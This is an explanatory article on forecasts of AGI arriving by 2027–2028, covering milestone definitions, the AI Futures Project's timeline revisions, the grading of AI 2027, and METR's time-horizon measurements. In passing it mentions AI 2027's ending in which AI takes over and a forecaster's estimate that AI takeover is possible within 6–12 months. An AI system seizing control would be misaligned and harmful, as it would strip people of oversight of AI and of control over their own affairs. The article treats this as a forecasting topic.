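# Forecasts of AGI by 2027–2028 and what they imply for AI progress and its impact

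## What does "AGI by 2027 or 2028" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive work. In 2026 several forecasters came to think that something close to it could arrive within a year or two. The most detailed of their forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts dates for several stages of AI progress and revises them every few months. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) says that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. "AGI by 2027 or 2028" is therefore shorthand for at least two claims about different capabilities, with different odds. Both assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

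Four organisations supply most of the forecasts and data. The AI Futures Project's lead forecasters are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who has ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario the two wrote with three co-authors that describes how superhuman AI might arrive during 2027. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI systems can do on their own and how much they speed up AI research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the largest single reason for the November revision. Epoch AI gathers data on computing power, benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue. Forethought studies what would follow once AI automates AI research.

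### Milestones in place of "AGI"

Small changes in the definition of AGI can shift its forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every human occupation. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which cites that survey, mostly replaces the term with a series of narrower milestones, each with its own test.

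The first is the **Automated Coder (AC)**, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers may still be useful then, because the test compares AI alone with people alone, and a company that has both may well go faster than with either. In the model's stricter version, the AI must match the output of today's human coders working without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power.

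AC is a weaker milestone than the "superhuman coder" the AI Futures Project used in 2025. Its *Takeoff Forecast* required that an AI company be able to run 30 times as many agents as it had human researchers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. The group's 2025 forecasts for the superhuman coder and its 2026 forecasts for AC are therefore for different milestones.

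Research requires coding, but it also requires choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results, a skill that forecasters call research taste. A **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)** has both skills. The company would now rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The AI would read the latest results, drop some lines of work, design the next experiments and write the code for them, at least as fast as those human researchers could.

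**Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** equals or beats the leading human experts in virtually every kind of cognitive work, not only in AI research. The AI Futures Project means this milestone when it plots its "AGI" forecasts. To qualify, an AI placed in the present-day economy, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, would have to be able to fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely, such as tax adviser, translator and actuary. It would only need to be able to take over any tenth of these jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. A forecast date for TED-AI is when AI could do these jobs, and people might keep doing them for some time afterward.

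**Superintelligence (ASI)** is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, "much better" means that the gap between the AI and the best human is twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. *AI 2027* depicts such a system, Agent-5, in its November 2027 chapter, which Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* quotes. Agent-5's 400,000 copies share one memory, and in AI research each copy's lead over the most gifted human is double that person's lead over an ordinary scientist at a top laboratory.

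For a related milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, the model measures such gaps in standard deviations. Suppose the best researcher at a company is one in a thousand, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The AI must then be another 6.2 above that researcher, or 9.3 above the median. On a normal curve, that is roughly one person in 10<sup>20</sup>, far more people than have ever lived. The doubling rule makes the definition precise, but we can't measure whether an AI meets it because there is no data at that end of the scale.

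Another reason to put less trust in the dates for the higher milestones is that the model is built to track AI's ability to automate research on AI software, and its developers describe the step from there to general ability as very rough. A TED-AI date therefore has all the uncertainty of the SAR date, plus the uncertainty of that step.

Other forecasters use other milestones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave at least a 60% chance in *Automating AI Research* (2026) of AI that could plausibly build its own successor, with no human involved, by the end of 2028. Three months earlier, METR had published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Clark's milestone looks at least as demanding as METR's, but his date is earlier, so definitions alone probably do not explain the difference. Some people who discuss timelines mean when AI will have certain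 effects, rather than capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the time until a system exists, the time until it changes the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the course of events.

### The most likely year, the median and the chance before 2028

Even for a single milestone, "2027" can refer to three different numbers. Here is an invented forecast from the start of 2026.

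| Arrival | Chance in this period | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031 | 7% | 70% |
| 2032–2040 | 18% | 88% |
| After 2040, or never | 12% | 100% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027, because no other year has as much as a 20% chance. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls in 2029. The chance of arrival before 2028 is 30%. All three numbers describe the same opinion, so a person can consistently believe that 2027 is the most likely year and that the milestone will probably not arrive by the end of 2027.

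The mode comes before the median because the distribution is lopsided. AGI can arrive only a little sooner than expected, but many decades later. Real forecasts have this shape, and are often more lopsided. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists Lifland's 10% point for the Automated Coder as June 2027, his median as January 2030 and his 90% point as October 2070. His median is therefore less than three years after the 10% point but more than forty years before the 90% point.

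This explains the title of *AI 2027*. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The authors also had a practical reason for keeping 2027. Lifland recalled in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when drafting began in early 2024. That median then moved later, but shifting the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

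When the group published a new model in December 2025, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others exaggerated the change in its forecast by comparing the old mode with the new model's output at median settings. With the figures in the table, quoting the mode one year and the median the next would make a forecaster seem to have moved from 2027 to 2029 even if the forecast had not changed.

A scenario also differs from a forecast in its details. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose what it thought most likely on the main points, then had to fill in details that were each improbable. Choosing the most likely event at every step would have made the story too calm. Lifland gave the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The most likely story for each month leaves it out, but the chance that at least one such event happens over two years is 1 − 0.97<sup>24</sup>,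 or about 52%. A wrong detail in *AI 2027* is therefore much weaker evidence against the forecast than a wrong pace.

### Dates that assume nobody slows down

Until the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates accounted for governments or companies slowing AI development. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some of its forecasters were assuming they did not. In August 2026, the project decided that its forecasts would describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts still account for shortages, since the model allows for slower growth in computing power, but they exclude deliberate decisions to slow development.

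The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development, and a 10% chance if there is a serious slowdown, which the forecaster considers 40% likely. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%, but the published figure would be 60%. A colleague who publishes 40% may agree with this forecaster on every technical question.

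Someone using these dates to decide whether to slow AI down wants the conditional number, because it describes what happens if no one acts. An investor or a school leaver wants the unconditional number, and has to estimate the odds of a slowdown to get it. Because the group changed its rule, dates from before and after August 2026 are not perfectly comparable.

### What forecasters measure

Nobody can observe a milestone before it arrives, so forecasters track quantities that they hope lead up to it.

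*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Experiment compute* is the computing power researchers use to test ideas rather than to train the final model. A company with many good ideas but few chips can't test all the ideas at once.

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a company uses 4 times as many operations and improved algorithms get 3 times as much out of each, effective compute grows 12-fold. Older models drew the same distinction. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, for example, separates "physical" from "effective" operations.

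The *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* combines many benchmark results into one score, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI. The AI Futures Project assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of ECI points. In August 2026 it used its model to estimate that the leading systems scored 161 and were gaining 15 points a year.

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. An AI with a four-hour horizon at 50% succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though it may finish each in minutes. The same system's 80% horizon is shorter, because it reaches that success rate only on easier tasks.

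*Uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, so 2x uplift means the work takes half the time. *Pace of progress* is how fast AI capabilities improve compared with some past period. Pace rises far less than uplift because progress also depends on other inputs, such as chips, that don't increase with labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes a labour uplift of roughly 4x to 9x at first, and perhaps 10x once the faster research has used up the easier ideas. By this rough calculation, saying that AI has doubled a company's rate of progress is a much stronger claim than saying it has made the staff twice as productive.

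### Forecasting a date and assuming one

People reason about an early date in two ways. Forecasters start from evidence, such as a trend in time horizons or uplift, and estimate a probability for each year. Others assume that a milestone arrives in 2027 and work out what else would have to be true, or what would follow. They can do this without thinking 2027 is likely.

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model shows how the second method works. It runs many simulations, each with different values for the uncertain quantities. One of these quantities is how strongly AI progress feeds on itself after AI has taken over AI research. This feedback was at least as strong as the group had assumed for *AI 2027* in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs in which the superhuman coder arrived in 2027. So within the model, an early date is evidence that progress will be fast afterwards. The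 two are correlated because some of the same values produce both, and because the modellers built in a link between progress in coding and progress in research taste.

Forethought's work belongs to the second kind. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* assumes that AI research has been automated and examines whether better software, without new chips, would then make AI dramatically more capable. Its conclusions could be right even if automation comes in 2040, so they don't support a date of 2027.

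*AI 2027* used the method on a happier assumption. After finishing an ending in which AI takes over, Lifland and his co-authors assumed that things went well and tried to work out how. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted a version in which the world had much longer than two or three months to make its AI safe. They tried for a while but could not write one whose international politics they found realistic, so the hopeful ending they published depends on a short delay being enough.

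## How have forecasts moved since early 2025?

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the AI Futures Project's two lead forecasters moved their AGI dates two and a half to three and a half years later. They then moved the dates modestly earlier in April and August 2026, and much earlier in November. In the table below, "AGI" means TED-AI, and forecasts are medians unless the entry gives odds.

| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Stated reason |
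|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | Colleagues' work on the gaps between benchmarks and real ability |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 | Models giving 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, plus an allowance for their errors |
| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2033 | Corrections to the model; signs that AI was slowing some people's work |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | End of 2029 | A discussion with another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt |
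| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Late 2029 | New model |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | December 2030 | New model; events slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AC | Early 2032 | New model, plus an allowance for its errors |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AGI | January 2035 | New model, with a faster takeoff than it gave |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Mid-2028 | Faster progress in AI coding than expected |
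| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in AI coding than expected |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | November 2027 | Three methods giving similar dates |
| August 2026 | Halstead | AC | January 2029 | Model's result, with more uncertainty added |
| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | January 2030 | Model's result, moved later for unknown errors and possible data shortages |
| November 2026 | All authors | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |
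| November 2026 | All authors | AGI | 35–65% before 2028 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

The entries up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project, which compiled a history of its forecasters' statements that month. The later entries come from its April update and from the posts by Lifland and colleagues in August and November.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Forecasts began to move later before *AI 2027* came out. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since he joined OpenAI in late 2022. In February 2025 he changed it to 2028, mainly because of an argument Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about what AI would still lack after doing well on benchmarks. When the scenario appeared two months later, its co-author Scott Alexander suggested in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. His own median was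 later than Kokotajlo's.

Progress that summer disappointed people who had expected it to be very fast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for a big jump, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours at 50% success by August, but no such jump came. Yet the time horizon measured by METR was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. Forecasts moved later even though progress sped up, because the earliest dates had required a larger speedup.

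The largest apparent revision came in December 2025 with the new AI Futures Model. At Lifland's median settings, it forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, whereas the older model had forecast one in January 2027 or September 2028, depending on how one extrapolated time horizons. The AI Futures Project attributed only about 0.6 years of the five-year gap between January 2027 and December 2031 to time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from changes to the modelling, mainly a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

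Lifland's personal forecast moved less than the model's. In April 2025 his median for the superhuman coder was already 2030, more than a year later than the model's, because he suspected the model had flaws. Kokotajlo mostly trusted the new model over his intuition that events would follow roughly the order of *AI 2027* but take a year or two longer.

In the same post, Kokotajlo said he would move to earlier dates if benchmark trends kept up their pace, or if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026. He thought it more likely than not that the trends would slow within a year or two. By April 2026 they had not slowed. Time horizons were still growing at the faster rate seen since 2024, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $10 billion and was still growing tenfold each year. The AI Futures Project moved its medians for AC and AGI earlier by about a year and a half.

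The August revision was smaller, and the forecasters reported being somewhat more confident than before. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7x acceleration to AI. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%. In August he had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the forecasters expected it in 2027, the year Kokotajlo had recently forecast for the easier AC.

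### Did Kokotajlo move AGI to 2034?

In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) incorrectly reported in October that he had moved it from 2027 to 2034 that January. By October, his median for AC was November 2027.

The 2034 date was for superintelligence, as an *Inc* article reported in January. The article's text survives in a blog's repost, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026). The date probably came from the website of the AI Futures Model, which then opened on the results for Lifland's median settings. According to the AI Futures Project, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* all treated those results as Kokotajlo's view. So a date for superintelligence, calculated with Lifland's settings, was taken as Kokotajlo's date for AGI.

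The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's forecasts had moved later. The *Guardian* opened its report, which ran in Ireland as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, by correctly saying that he now expected autonomous coding to take longer. But his median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years since *AI 2027*, not the seven years implied by "2027 to 2034". When a commenter asked whether the group had complained, Lifland replied that it had written to each publication's contact address. One publication answered and denied that its article contained an error.

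### Grading "AI 2027" against events

*AI 2027* contains many dated numbers, so its pace can be compared with that of real events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each quantity a pace, where 1x means on schedule and 0.5x means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October, after six months, so its valuation grew at about a third of the scenario's pace.

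OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, exceeding the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system got 74.5%. Averaging across categories of prediction put progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, which the graders summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging across individual predictions gave higher figures, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the graders trusted these less. They raised their estimate to 75% in July 2026, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%, depending on which metrics were used and how they were averaged.

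Dividing the time a scenario allows for a milestone by the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario gives the time the milestone would take at that pace. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. If its scenario has full coding automation arriving at the start of 2027 and superintelligence at the end of that year, they take 21 and 33 months. At 75% of the scenario's pace, coding automation would take 21 ÷ 0.75 = 28 months and arrive in August 2027.

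| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

These dates agree with the group's own, which are late 2027 to mid-2029 at a pace of 65%, and mid-2027 for coding automation at 75%. The method is sensitive to small errors, since changing the pace from 60% to 90% shifts the date for coding automation by a year and the date for superintelligence by a year and a half.

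The effect of a delay on later predictions also depends on whether it is fixed or proportional. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's review from autumn 2025, found that everything predicted for August had happened by the end of September, and described progress as about one month behind. But if five months of predicted progress took six months, progress ran at 83% of the predicted pace. At that rate, coding automation would come in May 2027, four months late, and superintelligence would come more than six months late.

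A constant pace is a strong assumption. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future. When they allowed for this in February, the projected takeoff moved from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Progress in the story accelerates because AI does more of the research, so a pace measured in the first year, when AI contributed little, may not hold in the third.

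This made AI's uplift to software research the most important of the graded quantities, and it was among the worst misses. Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The graders' side replied that AI companies' revenue, which is closer to real usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario. The uplift score was also low partly because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, which put the real starting point below the scenario's. By November, however, AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by an amount that the scenario reaches five months later, if METR's estimate is right.

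The 65% and the later 70–90% are based on different sets of predictions. For the August grading, the group dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor SWE-bench result, and its late-2025 compute predictions. It also split uplift into a public and an internal figure. New data probably explains part of the rise, but the published averages don't show how much.

Whether progress appears to be on pace depends on which version of the forecast it is compared with. In February, METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04x the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66x the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

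The average leaves out politics, and a scenario that is nearly on schedule for technology can still be a poor guide to how governments will respond. In the scenario, by mid-2026 China has merged its AI projects and given them priority for computing power, and the leading American company has secured itself against criminal hackers and insiders. The graders judged that neither had happened by August. They also said their biggest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI, because the survey they had chosen showed no increase.

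### Forecasts from outside the group

METR's report also changed other people's forecast dates. In November, Mowshowitz collected several reactions, including those of the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Paul Christiano. A debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the clearest comparison because both answered the same question (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

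| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | November 2026 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | November 2026 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | November 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Under 50% in 2027, though not far under | November 2026 |
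| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | November 2026 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Possible within 6–12 months | November 2026 |

| Metaculus and Manifold, combined | AGI | 50% by 2030 | December 2025 |
| AI academics | Machines better at every task | Median 2047 | 2023 |

The last two rows predate the events that changed the other forecasts. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project quoted a combined figure from Metaculus, where people forecast for a score, and Manifold, where they bet play money. Each lead author of *AI 2027* had a later median for AGI in January 2026. Kokotajlo's was slightly later than the combined figure, and Lifland's was more than four years later.

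AI companies have tended to give the earliest dates. Anthropic predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected that prediction to be clearly false by the middle of the year, but said AI might by then speed up research engineering inside the leading companies by around 2x. Kokotajlo's estimate of the speedup for coding had already reached 2x in August 2026, so a forecaster can be right to reject the earliest date and still underestimate how quickly AI will progress before then.

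### How much of the disagreement is wording?

In surveys of the wider field, forecasts depend a great deal on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, academics expected one milestone by 2047 and another not until 2116, even though reaching the first seems to imply reaching the second. Answers also changed greatly when the survey asked for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of being reached, instead of the chance of reaching it by a given year. People with a settled forecast would give consistent answers to both.

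The effect is smaller for specialists. Lifland's medians for AC and AGI were three years apart in January 2026, and Kokotajlo's medians for AC and SAR were about a year apart in August. Switching between the group's milestones can therefore move a date by one to three years without any change in the forecaster's views. Forecasters using the group's model differ by about as much on the same milestone, with medians for AC in August ranging from November 2027 to January 2030.

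Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree even when they answer the same question. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave over 50%. The contrast between "2027" and "2040" exaggerates their disagreement, though, because the two dates refer to different things. To reach even odds, Erdil would need evidence four times as likely in a world where such AI arrives before 2029 as in one where it doesn't. He attributes the disagreement to whether better AI could keep improving AI research for a long time with a fixed stock of chips and data, and he doesn't think the existing evidence supports much confidence that it could.

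Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think they reveal little about real work. Epoch AI describes disagreement on this point as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize, and another year of rising scores would do little to resolve it.

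### What a reversal says about reliability

Forecasters should change their forecasts as evidence arrives, but they can change them too much. Uncertainty about a forecast with probability p can be measured as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the answer is known. If a forecaster reacts correctly to evidence, the squared changes in p should on average add up to the fall in uncertainty. If someone's probability of AGI before 2028 went from 45% to 20% and then to 50%, the squared changes would add up to 0.25² + 0.30² ≈ 0.15, while uncertainty would have risen slightly, from 0.2475 to 0.25. That can happen once to a good forecaster, but if it happened regularly, the forecaster would be overreacting to news.

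The AI Futures Project's swing is easier to excuse than this example because the group did not read the same evidence in opposite ways. It moved its forecast later in December 2025 mostly because it had corrected its model, including fixing a bug and accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. Its moves to earlier dates were mostly responses to events. But the corrections show that the choice of model alone could shift the forecast by several years, and the model's users can't know how many more corrections it will need.

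Changes of two or three years are also small compared with the forecasters' stated uncertainty. In December 2025, Lifland's 80% range for AC ran from mid-2027 to 2085, so his median could move by many years and still fall within it.

November is harder to excuse. In the August post, Lifland and colleagues were reassured that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all pointed to similar dates for AC. But the three methods were less independent than that suggests, because the same people chose the inputs for each. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simple uplift model before choosing his uplift settings. METR then published an estimate that the most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance. Either something unlikely happened, or METR's estimate is too high, or the August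 ranges were too narrow. Lifland and colleagues took the third possibility seriously enough to list hypotheses about where the model had gone wrong, but they reached no firm conclusion.

Over a longer period, most revisions have been toward earlier dates. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, and he moved it earlier five times, to 2031, before moving it later twice in 2025. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2029 in 2021. A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction was probably reacting too slowly to new evidence. On this record, both men underestimated AI progress for years and overestimated it for part of 2025.

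### Do people update more readily towards early dates?

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but he later concluded that people were too quick to move their forecasts earlier. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he called their updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and described people posting that METR's report had made them feel physically ill. He also listed news that should have moved some forecasts later if people weighed evidence evenly. For example, Google DeepMind had caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks, which is surprising if a company's progress now depends mainly on having the best internal AI.

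Mowshowitz explains the sudden shift differently. He thinks many of the November updates were months overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast their internal work was going, but people had waited for METR to confirm it. The delay made the updates look like an overreaction to METR's findings. He shares some of Tadepalli's worry, though, and thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

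The AI Futures Project can say in its defense that its forecasters moved their dates later for most of 2025. In April 2026 it counted the optimism of some AI company researchers as weak evidence for early dates. It argued that this was fair because there would have been good reason to doubt AC by 2029 if nobody at the companies had expected it.

The speed of the revisions supports Tadepalli's charge more than their direction does. Kokotajlo's median took about a year to move from 2027 to the end of 2030, in several steps. The November revision came five days after METR's report. The post warned that it had been written quickly, citing urgency, and that the modelling might contain errors. If AI might automate its own research within a year, a late warning does far more harm than a false alarm. That justifies publishing quickly, but it doesn't affect how likely the early date is.

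## How is an arrival date calculated from trends?

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster needs a quantity that rises as AI improves, its present level, its growth rate, and a guess at the level it will have reached when the milestone arrives. If the quantity doubles at a steady rate, the calculation is short:

months to the milestone = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(required level ÷ present level)

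The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. For instance, eightfold growth requires three doublings, or one year at four months per doubling.

For their August 2026 forecasts of the Automated Coder (AC), Lifland and colleagues used METR's time horizon, the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift to make separate estimates of how much effective compute AC would require. They then used their model to calculate when a company would have that much. A slowdown in chip supply therefore delays the forecast arrival of AC whichever quantity they use.

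### Time horizons

The method, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with people. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

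chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *H*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

*H* is the 50% horizon, since the chance of success is one half when *t* equals *H*. *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *H* ÷ 4<sup>1/*k*</sup>, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when *k* is 1.

A horizon averages over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also times people who are new to the project, so someone who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour task" much sooner.

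METR first estimated, in March 2025, that horizons doubled every seven months. It enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, and on the new set horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. The AI Futures Project's forecasters reacted more cautiously: in April, Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

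The forum post predicted that this pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks that a computer can mark. This used little computing power at first, but once it takes a large share of a company's computing power, it can't keep growing faster than the total. No slowdown had appeared by November, when The Information reported a doubling time of 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

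The required horizon is harder to estimate than the growth rate, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to AC. Lifland and colleagues aren't sure that any finite length does. For the 2025 model behind *AI 2027*, Lifland chose an 80% horizon of ten years and Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks. At four months per doubling, the difference between those two choices moves the arrival date by about 25 months.

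Until April 2026, Kokotajlo's figure was three years. He then cut it to one year because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February. Dividing the requirement by three removes 1.6 doublings, so his opinion of one model moved this method's date about six months earlier, independently of METR's measurements.

### Noise at the top of the scale

METR's test has few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks METR (2026) counted in January, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. When Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes more than 14 months to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end.

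METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to eight hours or 20 hours. More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000. METR would also have to find experienced programmers with a month to spare.

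By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It used longer and more open-ended tasks and reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

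Even so, progress was fast enough to be visible despite the noise. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the software forecasts much too conservative. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a work week, near the top of the range Cotra had forecast in January.

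The growth rate is also less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At four months per doubling, an error of that size would shift the forecast by about five months. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger programmers, a bias that remains untested. If so, the programmers' times understate how long those tasks are, and the true growth is faster than measured.

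However, the same proportional increase in time horizon may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The tenfold gain from GPT-4 (4 minutes, March 2023) to OpenAI's o1 (40 minutes, December 2024) was mostly within the 2-to-30-minute range. The 18-fold gain from o1 to Opus 4.6 was entirely above that range and took only 14 months. If Fithian is right, the usual chart understates the recent acceleration.

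A more serious concern is that METR's tasks may not resemble real work. They are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers to most of them. Models did worse on some of November's new tasks, which needed judgement instead, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

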